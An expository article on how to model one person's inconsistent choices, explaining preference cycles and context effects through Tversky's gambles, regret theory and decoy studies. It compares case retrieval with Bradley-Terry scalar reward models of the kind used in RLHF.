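# Modelling one person's inconsistent choices: case retrieval compared with a scalar reward

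## Background: one person's choices and two ways to model them

A preference model predicts which of several options a person will choose, based on choices the person has already made. Economists, psychologists and market researchers have long built such models, and developers of AI systems now use them to fit a system's output to what people want. Most models assume that a person has a ranking of the options and departs from it only by accident, but some people's choices do not fit any ranking.

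Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an imaginary student who lets his adviser choose between two of three campus locations each time they meet. He offers each pair 30 times. She chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. The modelling problem is to predict her choice when he next offers her the coffee shop and the alumni centre.

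A model based on the record for that pair gives the coffee shop a two-in-three chance of being chosen. A model that ranks the places must contradict at least one of the three majorities, possibly this one. A model that also uses the day of the week could predict every choice correctly, because the adviser teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and always picks the place nearest to that day's classroom.

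One way to model a person's choices is to give each option a single number, called a scalar reward, and predict that the person will tend to choose the option with the higher number. Another way, called case retrieval, is to store the person's past choices and predict a new choice from the most similar ones.

### Transitivity, cycles and context effects

Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, but juice to tea, breaks this rule. Their preferences form a cycle, a chain of pairwise preferences that returns to its starting option. Cycles can include more than three options, but Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three unless some pair is an exact tie. A search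 for cycles in a person's recorded choices can therefore look at groups of three options.

People do not always answer the same question the same way, so the definition needs a convention for repeated choices. The usual one, which Tversky (1969) adopted in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, is that a person prefers A to B if they choose A more than half the time. By that convention the adviser's preferences form a cycle, even though she ranks the options consistently on any given day.

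A context effect is a change in the relative choice of two options caused by the other options on offer. Suppose someone is choosing between a flat near work at 1,200 a month and a distant one at 900. Adding a third flat at 1,300, slightly farther from work than the first, can draw people towards the first flat, which is better than the third on both counts. This is the attraction effect. If the added flat is instead next door to the office at 1,600, the 1,200 flat becomes the middle option and may gain for that reason, which is the compromise effect. Definitions differ in strictness. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) requires only that the added option increase preference for the favoured one, while *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) uses "attraction effect" only when the added option reverses the choice between the original two.

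Both effects violate a condition that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the choice between A and B not depend on whether C is available. A diner violates it by choosing apple pie over blueberry, then switching to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. When choices are probabilistic, the condition requires that a diner who picks apple twice as often as blueberry when those are the only pies still do so when cherry is added. *DeepHalo* (2026), which presents a neural network for modelling choices, describes context effects in general as departures from this condition. A person can show cycles without context effects, or the reverse, because a cycle can arise from choices between pairs while a context effect requires a menu of at least three options.

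### Slips, changes of mind and stable cycles

The same cycle in a person's recorded choices can have different causes. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, separates random error, preferences that change over time, and preferences that are themselves intransitive.

Random errors are slips in which the person misreads the question, misremembers, or presses the wrong button. The error rate is the probability that a response differs from the preference the person holds at that moment. Even a low error rate can produce cycles. Suppose a person has a fixed ranking of three options and compares each pair once, with an error rate of 10%. Their answers form a cycle if they slip only on the comparison between the best and worst options, or only on the other two comparisons. The probability of a cycle is therefore 9%.

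The adviser's preferences change from day to day. On a third of days she ranks the alumni centre first, the library second and the coffee shop third. On another third her order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on the rest it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* describes the general model, in which a person draws one ranking from a set at each choice. The probability of choosing A over B is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. The adviser therefore has a two-thirds probability of choosing the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, even though she never makes a mistake in following her ranking.

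Real people's choices can also be unstable in this way and still be transitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports an experiment in which people with damage to a frontal region of the brain made ten different pairwise choices 15 times each in three categories (art, brands and gambles). Their answers varied between repetitions, but the study found that every one of these participants was consistent with a probabilistic model of transitive choice.

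Stable preferences that do not form a ranking usually come from a rule for comparing two options. Birnbaum gives three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes in pounds: X pays 15, 15 or 3; Y always pays 10; Z pays 27, 5 or 5. If the gambles are independent, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, without making a mistake or changing their mind.

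Birnbaum looked for these causes in one experiment, putting each choice to 22 people 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Most were consistent with transitivity, but 7 showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences changed during the study. Earlier researchers had designed the gambles to bring out cycles, so we can't infer from 7 in 22 how often people's choices cycle when they pick flats or meeting places.

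With a less detailed record, the causes are hard to tell apart. Retest agreement, the share of repeated choices on which a person gives the same answer, does not separate them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every disagreement came from independent slips in a two-way choice, that figure would imply an error rate of about 20% per choice. But participants may also have changed their minds over the three days, and the agreement rate does not show how many disagreements came from each cause. Agreement was higher when the person had first called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

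Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that a person may hold conflicting priorities, such as saving the most lives and saving their own mother, and have no settled way of trading one against the other. When forced to choose, the person may answer arbitrarily. In a record of their choices, this looks like a high error rate, even though they had no settled preference for the answers to contradict.

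### One score per option

The standard scalar-reward model is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score r and sets

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give each option a probability of 50%, and a lead of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives the higher-scoring option a probability of two in three. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. The fitted scores give a prediction for any pair, including pairs the person has never faced.

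These predictions are always transitive, and the proof takes two lines:

If P(A over B) > 1/2 and P(B over C) > 1/2, then r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C). It follows that r(A) > r(C), so P(A over C) > 1/2.

None of this depends on the logistic function. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, when there are no ties, scores can be assigned so that the majority choice in every pair gets the higher score if and only if the preferences contain no cycle.

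The Bradley-Terry formula requires more than a consistent order. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows this with an example that happens to use the same numbers as the adviser's. The score differences around any three options must sum to zero: r(A) − r(B) + r(B) − r(C) + r(C) − r(A) = 0. But three probabilities of two thirds require three differences of 0.69 each, which sum to about 2.08. So a model that fits the adviser's first two pairs exactly has to predict that she will choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop 80% of the time, when she chose it 33% of the time. If the model is instead fitted to all 90 choices, it gives all three places the same score, because each won 30 of its 60 comparisons, and every prediction is 50%.

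The model also cannot represent context effects. Its usual extension to larger menus, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) set out for rankings in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, makes an option's chance of coming first proportional to e^r, where r is the option's reward. The odds of A against B are then e^(r(A) − r(B)) whatever else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

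Engineers accept these limits because a single number is convenient. In AI development, a scalar reward takes the form of a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The scores can be used to predict which of two responses a person will judge better. They can also be used to choose among outputs, as in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A third use is training. Raheja and Pochhi describe the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a language model on good examples, then fit a reward model to people's pairwise choices, and finally adjust the language model to produce responses that score higher without moving it far from where it started. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM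 Personalization* (2026) describes both training and best-of-N sampling with a reward function for one user. Both uses need one response to rank highest, but none does when a person's choices among three responses form a cycle.

### Looking up similar past choices

Case retrieval uses stored records of past choices instead of scores. Each record, called a case, contains the options shown, the circumstances and the option chosen. A prediction takes three steps.

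1. Store each choice the person makes as a case.
2. When a new choice comes up, find the stored cases most like it.
3. Let those cases vote, perhaps giving closer matches more weight, and report the share of the vote for each option as its probability.

If the student has stored only the places, a new offer of the coffee shop and the alumni centre retrieves 30 cases, which vote 20 to 10 for the coffee shop. In each of the other pairs, the winner also gets two thirds of the vote, so the predictions reproduce the cycle. This is possible because each pair has its own vote, with no score shared across pairs. If the student has also stored the day, a Friday offer retrieves Friday cases and the vote is unanimous. Storing the whole menu in each case can reproduce a context effect in the same way, since menus with the decoy flat will match others that include it.

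Case retrieval treats a mistaken choice like any other stored case. With 30 matching cases, one mistake hardly affects the vote, but with only one or two, it may decide the prediction. Because a person seldom faces exactly the same options twice, somebody also has to judge which past choices resemble the new one.

Personalised AI systems already use the lookup step, though often on a user's texts rather than their choices. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses BM25, a standard word-matching score, to retrieve three of a user's past tweets or six of their past questions. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a personalisation benchmark, includes a condition in which the model retrieves relevant stored memories to help it select a response, without learning a profile of the user.

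### Cycles in one person and cycles in a crowd

Much of the writing on cycles in AI preference data is about a different problem, where a cycle appears only after someone pools the choices of people who disagree. Liu and colleagues give the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. A third of a population ranks three responses 1, 2, 3; another third ranks them 2, 3, 1; the last third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Two thirds then prefer the first response to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. The arithmetic is the same as in the adviser example, with groups of people in place of days of the week. In the ranking models Liu and colleagues study, if there are at least three people, the probability of at least one such cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

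In that argument, Liu and colleagues assume that every individual has a ranking, arguing that cyclic preferences would make it "impossible to align with a single individual, let alone a group". Their theorem on scores also applies to a single person's cycle, but their explanation of how cycles arise does not.

When a cycle comes from pooling several people's choices, a developer can remove it by fitting a separate model to each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, argue for reward models that adapt to the user even where there is no cycle. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other, a system that always gives the majority's answer will always give 49% of users the answer they like less. Separating people does not help when the whole record comes from one person, but it may still be possible to split that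 record by circumstance, as the adviser's can be split by day of the week.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, apply the crowd explanation to a single chooser. They had seven language models make repeated pairwise choices in four tasks and found cycles that one ranking plus independent noise could not explain, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. A language model learns from text by millions of authors, so it could plausibly contain many people's rankings. Testing whether a person's cycles have the same structure requires data from that person.

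### Three purposes

Which prediction is right for the adviser's next choice depends partly on what the prediction is for.

The first purpose is to predict what the person will do. For example, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* tests whether language models that imitate particular people can predict their purchases in settings designed to produce the attraction and compromise effects. A model built for this purpose is judged only against the person's actual behaviour, so failing to reproduce a real context effect is an error.

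A model can also be used to make judgments in the person's place. Flanigan and Si study how to learn a decision rule that reflects one individual's views, and they cite work on who should receive a donated kidney and how to allocate food to food banks. A model used this way should give the verdict the person would stand by, so it should not reproduce slips in their past answers, even if it could do so accurately.

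A system may also act on the person's behalf, and then the person lives with the results. If the adviser once clicked on the library by mistake on a Friday, a forecaster might allow for her repeating the mistake, but an assistant booking next Friday's meeting should choose the coffee shop.

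## How cycles and context effects arise in one person's choices

A scalar reward scores each option as if the person had judged it alone. People often compare options attribute by attribute instead, so their view of one option depends on the others presented with it. Several ways of comparing produce cycles, and each produces a different pattern in a record of choices.

### Ignoring small differences

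Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. She chooses the candidate with the higher IQ score if the two scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise the one with more experience. Ann scores 120 and has six years of experience, Ben scores 122 and has four, and Cal scores 124 and has two. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Cal, because the scores in each pair differ by only two points and the first candidate has more experience. But she prefers Cal to Ann, because their scores differ by four points. Her preferences form a cycle even though she applied the same rule each time.

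Tversky, who uses a similar example, calls the rule a lexicographic semiorder. With two attributes it works as follows:

1. Compare the options on the main attribute.
2. If they differ by more than a threshold, choose the one that is better on that attribute.
3. Otherwise, choose the one that is better on the other attribute.

The cycle arises because small differences add up. Ann and Ben count as equally bright, and so do Ben and Cal, but Ann and Cal do not.

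Tversky suspects that shoppers do the same with prices. A man sets out to buy a basic compact car for $2,089. He adds power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, because the increase seems negligible. He likewise accepts a radio for $47, power brakes for $64 and so on, until the price reaches $2,593. He may then prefer the basic car, because he would not pay $504 for all the extras together.

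To find this rule in someone's choices, a researcher can order the options by the main attribute. Someone who follows the rule will use the minor attribute to choose between neighbouring options and the main attribute to choose between distant ones. Their cycles will also run in one direction, with several small steps along the order and one jump back, whereas random slips produce cycles in both directions.

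### Tversky's gambles

Tversky used the rule to design five gambles that might make people's choices cycle. Each gamble paid a fixed sum with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Probability of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

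Each gamble had its own card, which gave the payoff as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, so payoffs were easier to compare than probabilities. Tversky expected some people to overlook a difference of 1/24 in probability and choose by payoff, but to choose by probability when the difference was large.

In a screening session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and between a and e. Tversky kept the eight who preferred the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and faced all ten pairs four times per session, which gave 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in choices between other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of a session, each student played one of their chosen gambles for money.

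Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, which is transitivity when the option a person chooses more often in a pair counts as the preferred one. All the violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted. By his test, they were statistically significant for five students. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes later reanalyses that give different numbers.

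Tversky's Subject 1 shows the pattern most clearly. Each entry in the table is the share of 20 presentations in which this student chose the row gamble over the column gamble.

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | .75 | .70 | .45 | .15 |
| **b** | | .85 | .65 | .40 |
| **c** | | | .80 | .60 |
| **d** | | | | .85 |

Subject 1 usually chose the gamble with the higher payoff when the two were one or two steps apart and the one with the higher probability when they were three or four steps apart. A lexicographic semiorder with a threshold of 2/24 on probability predicts the favourite in all ten pairs.

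No ranking comes close to that. Every gamble beats exactly two of the other four, so counting wins cannot rank them. Of the ten possible groups of three gambles, five form cycles: a-b-d, a-c-d, a-c-e, b-c-e and b-d-e. That is the most five options can produce, according to a formula Tversky quotes. Some of these cycles are weak, since d beat a only 11 times in 20. But in the longer cycle, a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e and e over a, each preferred gamble was chosen at least 75% of the time.

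*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) explains that where cycles appear depends on the person's threshold. If Subject 1 had ignored only differences of 1/24, each cycle of three would have consisted of neighbouring gambles, such as a, b and c. If Subject 1 had ignored differences up to 3/24, every cycle would have included both a and e. A person who ignored no differences, or all of them, would have ranked these five gambles consistently. Two people who follow the same rule with different thresholds can therefore cycle on different options, or one of them may not cycle at all.

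The spacing of the options matters too. Tversky gave 36 other undergraduates a single session with three sets of gambles and applied his screening criterion to each set. Thirteen met it with the original gambles, six when the steps in probability were twice as large, and eight when the steps in payoff were 10 cents instead of 25. Since Tversky selected both the gambles and the students, his experiment shows that cycles can be produced reliably, but not how often they occur in ordinary life.

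The students did not notice that their choices were intransitive. In an interview after the experiment, Subject 4 described the rule almost exactly, saying that he took the higher payoff when the difference between gambles was small and the higher probability when it was big. Asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they said they had paid it no special attention but were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. So people's own reports are not a reliable way to tell whether their choices form a ranking.

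Tversky suggests that people miss their own cycles because someone who has chosen y over x and then z over y usually settles on z without comparing it with x, which may no longer be available. If they do notice a conflict, they can explain it as a change of taste.

In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose which of two college applicants to admit. Each applicant had percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility, and those who ranked higher on ability ranked lower on the other two. Fifteen students passed a screening like the earlier one. Tversky used each student's first 45 choices to estimate how large a difference in ability had to be before it determined the choice, then gave each student five new applicants spaced to fit that threshold. Cycles appeared in 30.7% of the groups of three applicants. The best-fitting transitive probabilities would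 have produced 19.9%, and the best-fitting semiorder 30.2%. One student, faced with his own cycle, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but when he heard the rule he called it a reasonable way to choose.

### Weighing each difference

If Subject 1 had used a strict threshold and made errors at a constant rate, the share of choices for the higher payoff would have been equally high for gambles one and two steps apart, and equally low for those three and four steps apart. Instead, the average share fell from 81% at one step to 65% at two, 43% at three and 15% at four. The threshold may have varied from one choice to the next, or Subject 1 may have had no threshold and weighed the difference in payoff against the difference in probability each time.

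Tversky's additive difference model describes that kind of weighing. The person prefers x to y if

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0.

Here u₁(x) is the subjective value of x on the first attribute, and φ₁ determines how much a difference on that attribute counts. A disadvantage counts as much against an option as an equal advantage counts for it. If every φ is a straight line through zero, the sum rearranges into a total for x minus a total for y. Those totals are scalar rewards, so the preferences are transitive. If the φ functions curve differently, cycles become possible.

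In Tversky's gambles, suppose each 25-cent step in payoff counts for 1, while a difference in probability counts for 0.4 times the square of the number of steps. Large differences in probability then count disproportionately more than small ones. The logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model converts the total into a choice probability.

| Steps apart | Payoff advantage | Probability disadvantage | Predicted share choosing the higher payoff | Subject 1's average |
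|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 65% | 81% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 60% | 65% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 35% | 43% |
| 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 8% | 15% |

The weights are round numbers rather than fitted estimates, but they correctly predict the favourite in all ten pairs, and the predicted shares fall gradually, as Subject 1's did. Unlike the semiorder, this rule uses all the information about both gambles in every choice, so a cycle does not prove that the person overlooked something.

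Tversky proved exactly when the model rules out cycles. With one attribute, preferences are always transitive. With two, they are transitive only if both φ functions have the same shape, apart from a change of units. With three or more, every φ must be a straight line. So if a person weighs three attributes this way and even one φ is curved, some of the possible options must form a cycle, although an observer who doesn't know the shape of the curve may have trouble finding it.

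The semiorder is a limiting case of the model, in which one φ stays at zero until the difference passes the threshold. Ranyard and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of rule on Tversky's data and four replications, and found that the additive difference rule fitted significantly better for about a fifth of all participants.

The way options are presented also affects how people compare them. Tversky contrasts two political campaigns. In one, each candidate appears separately and discusses every issue, which encourages voters to form an overall opinion of each candidate. In the other, all the candidates respond to one issue at a time, which encourages voters to compare them issue by issue. Only issue-by-issue comparison can produce a cycle. The same person may therefore rank flats consistently after visiting them one at a time, but choose in a cycle when comparing them in a table of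 rents and travel times.

### Regret and the most probable winner

A person can also compare gambles outcome by outcome. Suppose a draw picks one of three tickets, and that ticket determines how many euros each gamble pays.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 40 |

All three options pay the same on average. A pays 20 more than B on one ticket and 10 less on the other two. Someone who dreads missing out on a large sum, and finds one gap of 20 worse than two gaps of 10, will choose A over B. B compares with C in the same way, and C with A, so this person will also choose B over C and C over A, which makes the choices a cycle.

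The example simplifies one in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2015), which also sets out the theory behind it. In regret theory, a person prefers x to y if the sum of pⱼ · Q(u(xⱼ) − u(yⱼ)) over all events is positive, where pⱼ is the probability of event j, u is the utility of money, and Q determines how much a gap in utility matters. If Q is a straight line, the rule is equivalent to comparing expected utilities, so no cycle can occur. If Q gives large gaps extra weight, it produces the cycle above.

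Regret theory can explain such cycles in principle, but an experiment by Baillon and colleagues gives little reason to expect them. They measured u and Q for each of 54 students and used the results to build gambles that should make that student's choices cycle. Of the 50 students they kept in the analysis, 35 had a curve that gives large gaps extra weight. Yet on any one set of three gambles, only 6% to 20% of students cycled. Choosing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, and the more realistic simulations of people who followed regret theory produced them about 50% of the time.

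A person who follows the most probable winner rule takes whichever gamble is more likely to pay more, ignoring the size of the gaps. With the three tickets above, this rule reverses the cycle, because B beats A on two of the three tickets, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two.

The same rule produces the cycle described in the previous section among the independent gambles X (15, 15, 3), Y (10, 10, 10) and Z (27, 5, 5). The least obvious preference in that cycle is Z over X. Z always wins when it pays 27, which has probability 1/3. It also wins when it pays 5 and X pays 3, which has probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so its total probability of winning is 5/9. Ranking the gambles by average payoff (11 for X, 10 for Y and 12.33 for Z) would instead put Z first and Y last.

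Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a situation where the rule makes sense. A fund manager will reward a broker for picking the portfolio that performs best over the year, whatever the margin. The broker therefore does best to pick the most probable winner of each pair, even if those picks form a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna designed the X, Y and Z gambles with this rule in mind, but the most common cycle among their participants ran the opposite way, so most of those who cycled must not have been following the rule.

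### How a third option changes the choice between two

Context effects also come from comparing options with one another, but they involve the whole menu. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, introduced the attraction effect with choices such as this one between six-packs of beer:

| Beer | Price | Quality rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
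| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The decoy costs the same as the target but is worse, so nobody has a reason to buy it. It is cheaper than the competitor, so the competitor does not beat it on both price and quality. Huber and colleagues gave 153 business students choices of this kind in six categories, including cars, restaurants and television sets. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, although the students chose the decoy only about 2% of the time.

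That figure compares groups of students who saw different menus, so a smaller test in the same study is more useful for modelling one person. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again from the same options without the decoys. The target's share was 53% without a decoy and 56% with one. In 69 of 552 choices, a student picked the target when the decoy was there and the competitor when it was not, but in 40 the student did the reverse. If those 40 are a fair measure of ordinary inconsistency, the decoys account for only about 29 of the 69. Huber and colleagues suspect that students who repeated their earlier answers weakened the effect.

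The decoy may produce the attraction effect by stretching the range of quality ratings from 20 points to 30, which makes the competitor's 20-point lead look smaller. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a still worse decoy, with a rating of 30, worked no better. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) proposes instead that people who are unsure of their preferences look for a reason to choose, and that they have one when an option beats another outright. In Simonson's experiment, the effect was stronger among students who expected to justify their choices to their class.

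Simonson predicted the compromise effect from the same idea, because a middle option is easy to defend when one does not know which attribute matters more. He tested this with 372 students. In one problem, students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% probability of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% probability. Some also read about a 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, and others about a 16-hour battery with a 6% risk, but neither of these was available to buy. Among students who read about the 10-hour battery, which made the 12-hour one the middle option, 66% chose the 12-hour battery, compared with 40% of those who read about the 16-hour battery.

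Across five product categories, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases. In most categories people could also choose the third option, which complicates the comparison. The battery comparison avoids that problem because every student chose between the same two options. Expecting to justify the choice made no clear difference to the compromise effect.

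In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. In the earlier choice between a near flat at 1,200 a month and a distant one at 900, adding a third flat in the building next to the first, also at 1,200, would mostly reduce the first flat's share. Tversky proposed an explanation in 1972 called elimination by aspects. The person picks a feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains.

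Suppose the flat-hunter starts with closeness to work 60% of the time and with low rent 40% of the time. Given the original two flats, they choose the near one 60% of the time. When its twin is added, the two near flats split that 60% equally, while the distant flat keeps its 40% and becomes the most frequent choice. The extension of the Bradley-Terry model to menus would keep the odds of each near flat against the distant one at 60 to 40, giving the distant flat only 25%.

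Huber and colleagues cite research that found the similarity effect in individuals' choices as well as in market shares. Market shares can show the effect even if no buyer's priorities change, since 60% of buyers, for example, may always want to live near work. But one person's choices can show it only if what matters most to that person varies from one occasion to the next.

The similarity effect changes the odds between two options without raising the probability of choosing either. Economists use the name regularity for the condition that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing another. Anyone who draws one ranking from a fixed set at each choice, as the adviser does, must satisfy it. As Butler and Pogrebna explain, such a person picks X from a menu of three only when the ranking puts X above both rivals, which cannot be more probable than the ranking putting X above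 one of them. An attraction effect that raises the target's own share breaks regularity, so it cannot be explained by changing priorities alone or by elimination by aspects, which also implies regularity.

The three effects can counteract one another. A new option just beyond an existing one makes the existing one the compromise but also competes with it directly. To limit this competition, Simonson placed the added television sets and flats some distance from the original pair.

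### When the attraction effect disappears

Most demonstrations of the attraction effect describe every option by two numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people could see or taste at least one attribute, or learned about it without numbers. The products included fruit, jelly beans, popcorn, hotel rooms with photographs and apartments with pictures of the view. None of the studies showed an attraction effect. In several, the decoy seemed to put people off the option it resembled, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. The share choosing grape Kool-Aid fell from 53% to 39% when a diluted grape drink was added, and the share choosing Volvic water fell from 70% to 52% when a bottle labelled Duck Fart Spring Water was added.

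To test whether the numbers were responsible, they changed only the display. They offered 507 people a choice between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, and gave some of them a decoy as well, a 23% chance of $507. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. A second experiment, with 791 people and smaller prizes, gave a similar result, with the share rising from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels.

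Tversky found cycles when he showed probabilities as pictures that looked very similar. His semiorder depends on differences that are hard to see, whereas the attraction effect seems to need differences that people can read exactly. A display that encourages cycles may therefore suppress the attraction effect, and vice versa.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, report that only 11 of 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect, across 23 product classes, gave a reliable result. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replies that such failures are unsurprising when people care much more about something else or are unlikely to notice that one option beats another. He maintains that properly designed studies often find the effect, particularly when price is one of the attributes. The question has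 since narrowed to which kinds of attribute allow the effect. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) examines whether quantitative and qualitative visual attributes differ in allowing it.

This evidence suggests that a person is most likely to show an attraction effect when comparing prices and ratings in a table, and that the effect may vanish or reverse when they taste the drinks or visit the flats. A model that learned the effect from online listings could therefore mispredict the same person's choices after they view the flats in person.

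### Context effects without a cycle

A cycle implies a context effect when all the options are offered together. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, note that independence of irrelevant alternatives implies weak stochastic transitivity, so a cycle, which violates transitivity, must also violate independence. In pairs, Subject 1's odds were 70 to 30 for a over c, 60 to 40 for c over e, and 85 to 15 for e over a. The product of these odds is about 20. In a single menu of a, c and e, the product of the corresponding odds is always exactly 1, provided that Subject 1 sometimes chooses each gamble. At least one of the three odds must therefore change when all three gambles are offered together.

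A context effect can occur without a cycle. Choosing between two beers at a time, a shopper might take a $2.60 beer over either of two $1.80 beers, and the $1.80 beer rated 50 over the one rated 40. These choices form a perfect ranking. Offered all three, she might take the beer rated 50 because it is plainly better value than the other $1.80 beer. This is an attraction effect, but her choices between pairs would form a cycle only if she preferred the beer rated 40 to the $2.60 beer, even though she prefers the $2.60 beer to the better $1.80 beer.

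The flat-hunter's choices are consistent in pairs as well. Each of the twin near flats beats the distant one 60% of the time, and the choice between the twins is 50/50. A Bradley-Terry model can match all three probabilities exactly, but it predicts that the distant flat gets 25% of the choices from the full menu, and the actual share is 40%. No number of pairwise choices would expose this error, so the modeller needs a record of choices from larger menus that includes the options the person turned down.

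## Testing whether a cycle is more than noise

Subject 1's majority choices among Tversky's gambles formed five cycles of three gambles. Before building a model to reproduce such cycles, a modeller needs to know whether someone who ranks the gambles could have produced them by making slips or changing their mind.

### Why single answers mislead

Someone who ranks A above B above C, and answers each pair once, produces a cycle by slipping only on A against C or only on the other two pairs. With an error rate of e for every pair, the probability is

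e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

If someone has a consistent ranking but errs independently on 10% of pairwise choices, any three options have a 9% chance of forming a cycle. Five options contain ten groups of three, so comparing all ten pairs will produce 0.9 cycles on average. The chance for each group peaks at 25%, when the error rate is 50% and every choice is effectively random.

At an error rate of 10%, slips produce a cycle in one direction with probability 8.1% and in the other with probability 0.9%. Birnbaum therefore rejects the common argument that a surplus of cycles in one direction proves intransitive preferences. Both slips and a lexicographic semiorder produce such a surplus.

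If some pairs are harder than others, slips can produce even more cycles. With error rates e₁ for A against B, e₂ for B against C and e₃ for A against C, the probability of a cycle is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃ + e₁e₂(1 − e₃). This reaches 50% when the person never slips on the first two pairs and slips half the time on the third.

The number of cycles does not measure how far someone is from having a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a person who ranks the numbers from 0 to 101 by size, except for one reversed pair. If the person reverses 0 and 2, there is one cycle, which passes through 1. If they reverse 0 and 101, there are 100 cycles, one through each number in between.

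### Collecting answers that can be tested

A better test needs repeated answers, and the modeller has to collect them in a way that separates the possible causes.

1. Put each pair to the person at least twice within a session, and hold several sessions.
2. Put other choices between the repeats, so that the person does not simply remember the last answer.
3. Swap the positions of the two options.
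4. Record when the person answered and how long they took.
5. Let the person answer "no preference" or "cannot compare".

Repeating a choice within a session mainly measures slips, while repeating it in a different session also picks up changes of mind. Regenwetter and colleagues had students make 818 choices, including practice rounds and fillers, with at least five other pairs from the same set between repeats of any pair of gambles. Birnbaum used short sessions of 26 choices that showed each pair twice, swapping the positions of the two gambles the second time. Someone who always pressed the same button would therefore contradict themselves on every pair, and someone who pressed at random would do so on about half of them.

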